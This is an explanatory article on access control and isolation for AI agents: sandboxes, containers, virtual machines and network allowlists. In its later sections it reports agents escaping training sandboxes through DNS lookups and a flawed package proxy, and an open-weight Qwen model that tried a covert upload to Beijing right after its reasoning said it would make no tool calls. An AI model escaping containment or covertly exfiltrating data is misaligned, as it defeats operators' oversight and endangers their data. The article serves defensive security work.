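# Access control and isolation of AI systems: separation from networks, data and other instances

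## What a model can be cut off from

Access control and isolation limit which networks, data and other running copies of a model an artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach. These measures depend on the fact that a model only produces output, mostly text, which other software has to turn into action. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, other code carries out the request, and the result comes back as further input. Whether a model is "cut off from the internet" therefore depends on the software and machines around it. The same model can be used in one product as a chatbot with no tools and in another to administer a company's servers.

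The model weights are a file of learned numbers that becomes the model when loaded on suitable hardware. An instance is one running use of a model, with its own task, and many instances can share the same weights. An instance's context is the text and other input it can take into account while it works, up to a maximum size. The harness is ordinary software that passes input to the model, carries out the model's requests, known as tool calls, and returns the results. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of a model with a weather tool. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model outputs the tool's name with "Paris" as the argument, and the developer's program looks up the temperature. The program then calls the model again with the temperature in the context, and the model answers in words. An agent is a model and its harness working through a task in many such steps.

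The harness controls what passes to and from the model. Anthropic notes that Claude never receives the code behind a tool, only a description of the tool and whatever result the harness sends back. An instance therefore has only the information stored in its weights during training and whatever the harness puts in its context. While the instance is running, an operator can restrict only the context.

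### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a software library, ready-made code that the developer's project depends on. The agent would go through much the same loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

1. The harness builds the context. It puts together general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folders and network access open to the agent, and the developer's request. Access can end here already, because the harness can leave a tool off the list and decline to run it.

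2. The model produces output. The output is a tool call that names the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and gives a command to print the file where the project lists its libraries. At this point nothing has happened to the developer's files. There is only a piece of text.

3. The harness reads the text and checks it against its rules. It can run the command, refuse it, or stop and ask the developer for approval.

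4. The command runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent's code has access only to what someone has granted. The operating system checks every file that the command tries to open and refuses those outside the permitted folders.

5. The result returns to the context. The harness appends the printed file to the earlier input and calls the model again. It can shorten or filter the result first, so an operator can hold back data here too.

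6. The model's next output is a command to download the new version, which means traffic has to leave the sandbox. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox. As Anthropic describes it, the proxy enforces limits on which internet domains a process can connect to, and asks the user about new ones.

7. The agent runs the project's tests and repairs whatever the new version broke, with another turn of the loop for each command and each edit. Then it sends the change to the team's shared code repository. The repository demands a credential (a password, key or token that proves a right of access) and can reject the change if the credential does not cover it.

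8. The model outputs an ordinary message in place of a tool call. The harness shows the message to the developer, and the loop ends.

Every refusal in this example comes from ordinary software or a person, and none needs the model's cooperation, so an operator can tighten or loosen the limits without changing the model's weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes permissions set in layers by the user, the project and the organisation, so that the same agent works under different policies in different places.

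The description of permissions in step 1 is only text. Codex gives the model a message about its sandbox, which presumably prevents some futile attempts, but the sandbox would refuse a forbidden write even without the message. A written rule is much weaker when no mechanism enforces it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and similar open-source assistants, which run on a user's own machine and can have access to files, email and online accounts. These assistants usually keep some of their security guidance in text files that only the model interprets, and later text in the context can override it.

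### Three separations

Separation from networks means an agent's code and tools cannot exchange traffic with some or all outside machines. It ranges from an allowlist, which permits only named destinations, to an air gap, where no network connection exists. Separation from data means the agent cannot read, or cannot change, particular files, databases, credentials or weights. Separation from other instances means one running instance of a model cannot read another's context or files, send it messages, or interfere with its work.

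A system can be cut off from networks, data or other instances separately. For example, an agent on a laptop with its network switched off can't send the medical records on the disk anywhere, but it can still read and alter all of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) restricted all of an agent's external network access except a relay to language models, and the agent still identified the organisation by name and inferred the operator's full name.

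The opposite case is an agent with the whole web open to it and an empty disk, which can visit any site but has nothing private to disclose. An agent can also use a connection without having access to its credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which an agent exchanges code with a remote repository over the network without ever handling the access token the exchange requires.

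The separation between instances also varies. Two offline agents that write to the same folder can still affect each other, since either can leave a file that the other will read into its context. Other systems give each task its own cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, which Zhou and colleagues say prevents one execution from contaminating another. Such a sandbox may still have internet access. Some designs allow sharing on purpose. Anthropic, for example, built its hosted service so that one instance can hand a sandbox over to another.

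The separations support one another. According to Anthropic, a sandbox for Claude Code must limit access to both files and the network to be effective. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent with unrestricted disk access may be able to change the settings that restrict the network.

AISI's protocol for testing agents divides the subject differently, into tooling, host and network. Tooling covers which tools a model gets and whether it can execute code, host covers the isolation of the agent's environment from the machine it runs on, and network covers contact with external systems. These axes classify limits by where an engineer installs them, which suits someone setting up a test. Classifying limits by what they cut the model off from makes explicit some things that the AISI axes leave implicit, especially other instances.

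### Two purposes

People isolate AI systems for two reasons. The first is to protect the world from the system. An agent may delete the wrong files, carry out a harmful request, or pursue an aim nobody gave it. The older idea of confining an advanced AI has the same purpose. The second reason is to protect the system from outsiders who want its data, credentials or weights.

A measure that protects a model's weights may do nothing to limit the model's actions, and vice versa. When a developer uses a commercial model, the weights sit on the provider's servers, so a sandbox on the developer's laptop doesn't protect them. Securing the provider's servers also won't stop an agent from deleting a folder on the laptop. Weight theft is especially bad because a thief with suitable hardware can run the model in their own harness, without any of the original harness's limits.

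Both purposes apply to prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in a web page or file, hoping that a model will treat it as an instruction. The attacker is an outsider, but the agent does the damage, using its own permissions. Limits on egress, the traffic that leaves an environment, serve both purposes. According to Anthropic, these limits stop a manipulated agent in Claude Code from leaking sensitive information and from downloading malware.

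Computer security has used a similar distinction for half a century. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. The panel distinguished the outsider, who must first break in, from the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and can write programs on the machine. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), defences against outsiders were largely adequate, but most systems had no adequate defence against the malicious user. An AI agent is in the malicious user's position, whatever its intentions, because someone has given it access to do a job and it can write and run code on the machine. Pirch and colleagues base their analysis on this likeness, treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the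 operating system that must stay secure whatever the user does.

### What an access mechanism has to satisfy

Access control means deciding who or what may use a resource and in what ways, and enforcing that decision. Isolation removes the paths between a system and a resource, or narrows them to a few points, called isolation boundaries, where a mechanism decides whether data or an action may pass. For example, access control can let an agent read a customer database but not change it, while isolation can leave the agent's sandbox with no route to the database at all. Real systems combine the two, because an isolated agent that could reach nothing would rarely be useful.

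The standard rule for deciding how much access to grant is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic source. The library update needs the project folder, one site that hosts packages and the right to submit a change, but not the developer's mailbox. The rule is hard to apply, partly because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand everything it will need. Pirch and colleagues add that users tire of approval requests and tend to grant too much. Anthropic raises another doubt about narrow permissions when discussing access tokens. Issuing a limited token assumes that the issuer knows what the model cannot do with it, and models keep improving, so the company chose to keep tokens entirely out of the sandbox's reach.

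The Air Force panel wrote such grants down as a matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or program that seeks access. Each column is an object, such as a file or device, and each cell holds the permitted kinds of use. For the library update, with a second agent at work on another project, the matrix might look like this:

| | Project folder | Package site | Repository token | Second agent's folder |
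|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's commands | read, write | download through the proxy | none | none |
| Proxy outside the sandbox | none | connect | use on the agent's behalf | none |
| Second agent's commands | none | download through the proxy | none | read, write |

An access matrix has no effect until something enforces it. Anderson recalled that in earlier decades a computer served one user at a time, and operators could isolate each run and guard it according to the data involved. Time-sharing put several people's programs in the same memory at once, so a program had to keep them apart. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against the list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that do this checking.

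The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because its checks are worthless if the program it controls can alter it. For agents, this is a reason to keep the harness separate from the code it supervises. AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that in Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, the main process handles the tool calls, while the commands they start can run in a separate environment. Anthropic at first put the harness of its hosted agents in the same container (a packaged, isolated environment) as credentials and the code that Claude generated, and later moved the harness outside. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-style assistants and found that all of them enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code has the same privileges as the access checks.

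The mechanism must always be invoked. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards. Agents easily break this requirement because they have many tools that run in different places. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers, which are outside programs that users connect to an agent to extend it, must supply their own safeguards, and web search has a separate setting for live access. An agent may therefore still have network access after a developer blocks it for shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox for individual commands has a similar gap, and Anthropic advises users who want all the tools behind one boundary to run the whole program inside a sandbox or container.

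The mechanism must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Military teams sent to break into computers had succeeded every time, but Anderson pointed out that even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown. The panel therefore accepted only a complete examination as grounds for trust. A second AI model that screens an agent's commands may catch many harmful ones, but it cannot meet this requirement, since nobody can yet verify a model's behaviour on every possible input.

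Anderson tested a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Even if the operating system is counted as the mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several break-ins had succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof either.

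A proxy that compares destinations with a short allowlist is easy to check, because a careful engineer can read all of its code. The sandbox around the agent's code is harder to check, because many sandboxes rely on the Linux kernel to keep programs apart. The kernel's source code runs to tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only part of it.

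## Isolating the code that a model runs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among running programs, organises the disk into files, and sends and receives network traffic. The processor runs every other program in a restricted mode, where it can calculate with the memory it already has but can't reach the disk, the network card or another program's memory. To use any of these, the program has to make a system call, a request that passes control to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the program has permission and, if so, does the work and returns the result.

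The command that printed a file in the library update would make dozens of system calls to start the program, find and open the file, read it and write out the text. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes software that Amazon built to run its cloud customers' code. The paper says that a trivial Linux program needs at least 15 different calls, and cites a count of 224 for a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux.

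A sandbox can block many of these requests, but the kernel code that handles the rest may contain bugs. According to *Security Model*, published by the makers of the widely used sandbox gVisor, attackers exploit bugs in this code more often than any other kind of bug. A program that exploits one may gain the kernel's privileges and bypass its checks. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the kernel the agent's code can reach on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox.

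### Restrictions on a single process

On Linux, a process (a running program) can give up rights before it starts untrusted code, and neither the process nor that code can regain them. The Linux feature Landlock limits the files and network ports that a process can use, and another feature, seccomp, blocks chosen system calls.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a sandbox for commands that agents run on a developer's own computer. The kernel enforces rules that the developer can fix in advance, such as which folders are readable. When a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to connect to, the kernel pauses the system call while a supervisor program outside the sandbox decides. The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. For example, it can allow network access while a package is being installed and withdraw it when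 testing begins, because tests usually don't need the network.

Startup time matters here because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a word, taking the median of 20 runs on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. The same command took about 44 times as long in Docker, the best-known container software, as in Sandlock. A Redis database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it, within measurement noise, but reached only about 76% of full speed in Docker. Sandlock's supervisor slows the network traffic it handles. A short exchange of messages took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a negligible difference beside a language model call that takes a tenth of a second or more.

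The agent's code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in any call that the rules permit could defeat the sandbox. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model, and for hostile code from many users they recommend a small virtual machine instead. Sandlock passed all ten of their checks of whether it allowed and refused the right things. Those checks show that the rules work in ordinary use, but not that they would survive an attack.

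A badly chosen rule can also defeat the sandbox, even if the kernel has no flaw. According to gVisor's documentation, someone has to tailor the list of permitted calls to each program, and some programs depend on very broad calls that are hard to permit safely.

### Containers

A container packages a program with the files and libraries it needs and gives it a private view of the machine. On Linux, namespaces give the container its own list of processes and its own network interfaces, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and seccomp filters its system calls. An agent in a container can install software and change settings as if it had a whole computer to itself, and the operator can delete everything afterwards.

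All the containers on a machine still use one kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents that manage clusters of servers, warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. A container is not always stronger than a well-restricted process, because both depend on the kernel and a strict Sandlock policy may expose less of it than a container with loose settings. The container's advantage is that code inside it cannot see the host's files and processes unless someone adds them.

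Operators can make containers safer by refusing more system calls, but each refusal may break a program that needs the call. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, so refusing rarely used calls could remove a lot of risk. But the operator of a service that runs arbitrary customer programs can't know which rare calls those programs need. Amazon's Lambda, which runs short pieces of customers' code on demand, originally relied on containers to isolate each customer's pieces of code from one another, but gave every customer a separate virtual machine.

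### User-space kernels

gVisor, which came from Google, puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges ("user space" is the term for where ordinary programs run). It intercepts every system call from the sandbox and answers it with its own code.

When a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it, and the request never reaches the host's kernel. Reading a file takes more steps because the data is on the host. By default, a separate helper process opens the file, if the sandbox's settings allow it, and gives the Sentry access. The Sentry never passes a program's call straight through to the host's kernel, and the process restrictions described above limit the few calls it makes itself.

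To escape gVisor, code would have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel. The two share no code, so the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. gVisor's developers also wrote the Sentry in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors common in the C code of ordinary kernels. gVisor does not prevent damage that the sandbox has permission to do, since code that takes over a program inside it keeps all the access the operator gave that program.

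The first drawback is compatibility, because a program can't use a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks. The second is speed, though the slowdown depends heavily on the workload. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for agents in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds added to each new network connection and a 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. The agents hardly slowed down, since they waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from the model. Engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant reported on gVisor's website in 2021 that its overhead was less than 1% for 70% of their applications and less than 3% for another 25%, though only after considerable work on the bottlenecks. A coding agent that builds a large project from thousands of small files would probably slow down more than an agent that mainly calls outside services.

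### Lightweight virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's virtualization features isolate it from the host. The agent's code can make any system call, and even take over the guest kernel, without gaining control of the host. When the guest tries to use a disk or network card, the processor pauses the guest and a program called a virtual machine monitor imitates the device.

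The dangerous faults are therefore in the monitor, in the part of the host's kernel that supports virtualization, or in the processor. QEMU, a long-established monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and emulates over 40 devices. Amazon's Firecracker has about 50,000 lines and emulates only a handful of devices: a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It still relies on about 120,000 lines of virtualization code in the Linux kernel. Firecracker also comes with a wrapper that restricts the monitor to 24 system calls and a short list of device commands, in case an attacker takes it over as well.

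Virtual machines used to take seconds or longer to start, which ruled them out for short jobs. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker, with a minimal kernel, reaches application code in less than 125 milliseconds. They tested it on a server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory, giving each virtual machine one core, 256 MB and no network. When they started 50 at once, with the settings already loaded, 99% booted within 146 milliseconds. A network interface added about 20 milliseconds, and Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900, so a full Ubuntu system for an agent would take longer than 125 milliseconds to start. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents, describes startup times in the low hundreds of milliseconds as fast enough to use a new Firecracker machine for every job.

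Firecracker used only about 3 MB of extra memory per virtual machine, against 131 MB for QEMU. But its disk and network speeds were far below the host's. It performed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of over 340,000, and carried about 15 gigabits of network traffic a second, against 44 for the host. Amazon expected to improve the disk figures, so these 2020 results may overstate the slowdown today.

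Kata Containers applies the same idea to existing container systems by running each container in its own virtual machine. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) reports that Kata uses more resources and starts more slowly than Docker, and rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers argue that virtual machines rely on it too, and that the code imitating a device can be more complicated than a simple system call. They have an interest in the comparison, but Amazon's decision to remove most devices from Firecracker supports their point. Ranking virtual machines above gVisor is therefore safer for a small monitor such as Firecracker than for virtual machines in general.

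Programs on the same processor can sometimes infer one another's data from timing and other side effects, and none of these sandboxes fully prevents this. Amazon's precautions include disabling a processor feature that lets two programs share a core.

### Airlock: a second machine for the checks

Even a strong virtual machine needs a supervisor to decide which files and sites the agent may use. If the supervisor runs inside the agent's virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine's kernel also takes over the supervisor. If it runs on the host, an agent that escapes to the host can take it over too. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, took this threat seriously partly because OpenAI had reported agents escaping from sandboxes during training.

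Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines. Both are confidential virtual machines, meaning that the processor and its firmware (low-level software built into the hardware) prevent even the host's operating system from accessing their memory. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. Its only two data connections, one for files and one for network traffic, lead to the supervisor's machine.

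When the agent wants to open a web page, its request goes to the supervisor's machine. The supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor makes it itself, adds any credential the site requires, and relays the data. File requests go through a similar check before the supervisor's machine reads or writes the disk. Even if the agent took complete control of its own machine, the supervisor would still treat every request from it as untrusted. The firmware also prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, which blocks the obvious way to bypass the supervisor.

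Judged by Anderson's requirements, Airlock makes the checks much harder to tamper with or bypass. It does less for the requirement that people can examine the mechanism completely, because the supervisor's machine runs its own Linux kernel, and the whole design depends on that machine and the firmware. An attacker who breaks into the supervisor's machine can defeat the policy. Airlock prepares for this by copying its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so the record up to the last few seconds before the break-in would survive.

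No commercial processor with the necessary Arm security features was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board that imitates those features in software. They put the loss of file performance and of latency for small messages at under 15%, and the loss of network bandwidth at half or more. The detailed results depend on the kind of use:

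| Operation | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Ordinary file reads and writes | at most 14% overhead |
| Small writes that must reach the disk before the program continues | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Round trip for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% slower |
| Bulk transfer between supervisor and agent | 51–70% lower throughput |

For a more realistic test, the team ran OpenClaw on 12 agent tasks, six times each, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. The average task took 7% longer with Airlock, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7. Local work such as running commands and opening files took 33% longer, but most of the total time was spent waiting for the model. The 7% figure is rough because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock. Adding the outside log raised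 the average to 95 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger records it.

Airlock can't check the purpose of a permitted action, so an agent that is allowed to write to a customer database can write nonsense there. The design also leaves some timing channels open, and its security depends on nobody physically attacking the hardware.

### How convenience weakens the walls

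An agent in a completely sealed virtual machine can't edit the developer's project, so developers give it some access to the host, most often through a shared folder. Docker offers a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines and gives them full administrator rights there. By default, its run command shares the current project folder, and the agent's edits appear on the host immediately. Docker warns that developer tools run some of the files in such a folder automatically. A harmful change could therefore take effect on the host even if the virtual machine has no flaws. Docker also offers a safer mode in which the agent can read the original project but edits a private copy, so the developer can inspect the changes before bringing them over.

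Firecracker gives each guest machine a virtual disk instead of shared folders, because the host's code for managing files is large and complicated, and a virtual disk keeps the guest away from much of it.

Graphics processors pose a similar problem. Agents that train or run models often need one, and it requires a driver, a large piece of privileged software. Amazon removed graphics support from the code it adapted for Firecracker, so the version that Agache and colleagues describe could not run jobs that needed a graphics processor. An operator can choose a virtual machine monitor that supports one, but then the agent's code can send requests to additional privileged software, and a flaw in that software could let the code escape the sandbox.

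Excess privileges can break a container's isolation even more directly. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, an operator can mark a container as privileged or give it access to the host's processes or one of the host's folders. Podala Narasimha calls these settings the most direct routes from a compromised container to the server beneath it, and proposes refusing all of them. The agent's code would also run without administrator rights, with read-only system files and limits on memory and processor time. The paper presents a design without measurements, but this advice follows closely from how containers work, since each of the refused settings removes part of the container's private view.

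Many developers don't use a separate sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. Among the 35, who could give more than one reason, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the security benefit didn't justify the effort.

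Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble getting networking to work, 8 disliked having to set up all their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Prasakis built SideKernel, a virtual machine for coding agents on Apple computers, to address these complaints. It automatically shares the current folder with the agent and lets the host reach network services that the agent starts. Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the folder, and that a malicious agent could expose a harmful service to the host. The design is based on the assumption that a sandbox with a few deliberate openings protects people better than a stricter one they won't use. The paper counts convenient features but doesn't test this assumption, and SideKernel has had no formal security review.

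The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech, and a third of the coding-agent users worked in security, so sandbox use among developers generally is probably lower than 38%. But 7 of the people who had "never" used a sandbox said their coding agent's built-in one was enough. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the share in this sample to 33 of 68, or just under half.

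## Limiting or removing network access

A virtual machine can stop an agent's code from taking over the host while still letting that code send the project's files to any computer on the internet. Operators need separate mechanisms to limit that traffic. They can choose among five levels of network access, from an open connection to an air gap.

### Five grades of access

With open network access, the agent's code can contact any machine its host can reach. On an office network, that often includes internal databases and administration pages as well as the public internet. Some internal services trust every computer on the same network.

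With an allowlist, a proxy blocks connections to every destination the operator hasn't listed. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, relays advice to use allowlists and to limit outbound connections to what is necessary, which applies the principle of least privilege to network traffic. A broad entry can undo much of the benefit. For example, if the list permits every address under a large hosting company's domain, the agent can contact any of that company's customers.

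A software mirror is a server that keeps copies of packages from public collections. If an agent is allowed to connect only to a mirror, it can install libraries but can't browse the web.

A sandbox with no network access cannot connect to any other machine. The harness outside it still delivers commands and collects results, so the agent can edit files and run tests with whatever is already on the disk.

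An air gap usually applies to a whole site. None of its computers has a wired or wireless connection to an outside network, and the model has to run inside the site.

The table shows the outcome of four requests under each grade, assuming that the allowlist includes a library's documentation site and a public package collection, and that the mirror serves packages but accepts no uploads.

| Request | Open access | Allowlist through a proxy | Software mirror only | No network | Air gap |
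|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a documentation page | works | works for the listed site | fails, unless a package includes its own documentation | fails, unless a copy is on the disk | works if staff have brought in a copy |
| Install a package | works from any source | works from the listed collection | works if the mirror has the package | fails, unless the package is on the disk | works from an internal mirror that staff have filled |
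| Query an internal database | works if the database accepts the connection | fails, unless a rule names the database | fails | fails | works if the database is inside the site and accepts the connection |
| Upload a file | works to any site that accepts it | works only if a listed site accepts uploads | fails | fails | works only to machines inside the site |

An air gap controls only what passes between a site and the outside world, so an agent inside the site may still have network access. A large air-gapped site may have its own databases, mirror and email, and an agent there could query a secret database that an agent in a sealed sandbox on an ordinary laptop could not reach. Operators of such a site can restrict an agent further by putting it in a sandbox with no network or limiting it to an allowlist of internal machines.

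### One request, from name lookup to reply

Docker's sandbox for coding agents, the small virtual machine described earlier, has a filtered network connection. If an agent inside it runs a command to fetch a page from a library's documentation site, the request has to satisfy the rules in Docker's *Isolation layers*.

The command has the site's name but needs its numerical address. It sends the name to a resolver, a program that looks names up in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System. Docker gives each sandbox an internal resolver that applies the network policy. This resolver receives only the name, not the rest of the request, and it can refuse to answer. The check is necessary because a lookup is itself outbound traffic. An ordinary resolver that doesn't have the answer passes the query on to other servers, including one run for the owner of the name. *Tracekit Box* refers to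 a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

Once it has the address, the command tries to open a connection. Most web pages and file transfers use the TCP protocol, and Docker sends all outbound TCP traffic to a proxy on the host. By default it turns off UDP, a simpler protocol common in video calls. It also blocks ICMP, which carries diagnostic messages. A filter that handled only web traffic would leave UDP and ICMP open. The sandbox also has its own isolated network, so the command can't connect directly to another sandbox. If the agent needs a service on the developer's computer, such as a test database, the policy applies to that connection too.

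The proxy checks the destination against the policy and makes the connection only if a rule permits it. Some programs ignore proxy settings, so Docker has a second proxy that intercepts their outgoing traffic and applies the same policy. This nearly meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, at least for traffic that starts inside the virtual machine.

How much a proxy can see depends on encryption. Most websites encrypt their traffic, and on an ordinary encrypted connection the proxy in *Tracekit Box* sees only the host, the port (a number that usually indicates the type of service) and the server name that the program sends as encryption begins. It can't see which page the program requests or what it uploads. A proxy can read more if it decrypts the traffic and re-encrypts it before passing it on, as Tracekit Box does for sites where it has to insert a credential.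 But the proxy then handles private data in readable form, which makes it a more attractive target.

A simple allowlist can also fail because a permitted name may lead to a machine that the operator never meant to expose. Tracekit Box therefore looks up the name on the host, outside the agent's control, and connects to exactly the address it checked. It blocks internal addresses even if the name is on the allowlist, and it blocks encrypted connections if the announced server name differs from the requested one.

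Docker's policy refuses connections to unlisted sites. Tracekit Box by default holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides. It looks up the site's name only after approval, so an unapproved name never leaves the host. At most 16 requests can wait at once, and an agent can open no more than 30 a minute. These caps limit how far an agent can flood the reviewer, though 30 requests a minute is still far more than anyone could judge carefully.

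If a permitted site responds, the page comes back over the same connection without further permission. An allowlist checks a page's source but not its contents, so a permitted documentation site may carry a prompt injection in a reader's comment, and a permitted package may contain malware. Once the page has come back, only the harness can filter the text before the model receives it.

An agent that is only permitted to read a site can still send it small amounts of data, because the agent chooses the address it requests. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide for people who run models on their own computers, describes an agent that fetched 11 invented web addresses while building a page. One of the addresses included a fragment of the page's own data, which left the machine as part of the request. The project's author checked all 11 addresses and found no secrets in them.

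### "No internet" as a claim about every path

An operator's claim that an agent has no internet access is false if the operator has overlooked even one path between the agent and the outside.

Some of these paths lead through services the operator has permitted. If such a service has its own connections and acts on the agent's requests, the agent may be able to reach whatever the service can. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws this principle from a test at OpenAI, where a flaw in a package proxy, the only service on an agent's allowlist, gave the agent a way to the internet. A service can also widen access while working as designed. *Tracekit Box* gives the example of a public server for Go programming language packages, which fetches material on a caller's behalf and so could relay data from the agent's workspace to a third party.

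For each service on an allowlist, the operator has to know what it can connect to and whether the agent can trigger those connections. Some software mirrors, for example, fetch missing packages from the internet on request, so the agent can trigger outside connections through them. A mirror that staff have filled in advance needs no outside connection, and the agent's access ends at the mirror. But someone has to predict which packages the work will need, and if they leave one out, the agent has to wait for it or manage without it.

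Docker's sandbox, like Codex's, doesn't cover local MCP servers, which run on the host. Code in the sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard but can't read what is already there. Docker advises users to check the clipboard before pasting anything on the host.

The network path to the model may be the easiest one to overlook. If a provider hosts the model, the harness has to send the provider the agent's context, including the contents of every file the agent reads. Confidential documents can therefore leave the organisation even when the sandbox has no network access. To prevent this, the operator has to run the model on the organisation's own hardware or keep those documents out of the agent's folder.

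Even a closed path needs testing, because the mechanism that closes it may fail without any sign. InsiderLLM's guide reports tests of several ways to cut off a stand-in agent on computers running Ubuntu. One was a setting in systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux systems, that is supposed to remove network access. For services started by an ordinary user, the setting appeared to work but let all the traffic through. A firewall rule meant only for the agent interfered with every other user's connections. Reading the configuration alone would not have revealed either problem.

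Tracekit Box leaves the network card out of the agent's virtual machine, so no network traffic can leave it directly. The only remaining connection is a channel to the host with three numbered ports, only one of which leads to the network proxy. The developer ran 13 checks of the whole system, including that the virtual machine has no network interface and can't reach the address where cloud servers obtain their credentials, and all 13 passed. Such tests cover only the paths that somebody thought of, which is a good reason to have few paths.

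### An attempted upload from a sealed sandbox

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, disclosed an incident that shows the value of giving a model no route to outside networks. The incident involved Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* disputes the common belief that data can't leave a company that runs such a model on its own servers.

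*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) describes an attempted upload while Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark for AI security agents. The model had to write a rule that detects when a malicious script is downloaded and then run. It inspected temporary files, the available utilities and the name lookup settings, then issued a command to upload a short test string to Alibaba Cloud storage in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would make no tool calls. The string contained none of the information the model had gathered, and the upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

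Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal detection rule when the company ran the same prompt again. Even at that rate, Cohere estimates that a service processing 10 million agent turns a week could see as many as 100 such calls, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

To look for a trigger, Cohere then gave the model the beginning of a network command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Between 23% and 36% of them used the internal address from which cloud servers obtain temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and hits on Cohere's watchlist of suspicious hosts rose from 0.5% to 23%.

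Most of the jump to 92% is unsurprising, because a command to save a download needs an address. If the watchlist hits are a share of the same continuations, the proportion of addresses that were suspicious doubled after the change, from about one in eight to one in four. Cohere had written the prompts to draw out this behaviour, and Franzen notes that the tests can't show how often the model would attempt such connections by itself.

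Nobody outside Alibaba knows the cause, and Cohere acknowledges that it can't tell whether the behavior was designed deliberately or left over from training. Several security practitioners suggested a third possibility, that the model was trying out activity related to its detection rule. But Franzen points out that the rule concerned downloads, while the model attempted an upload.

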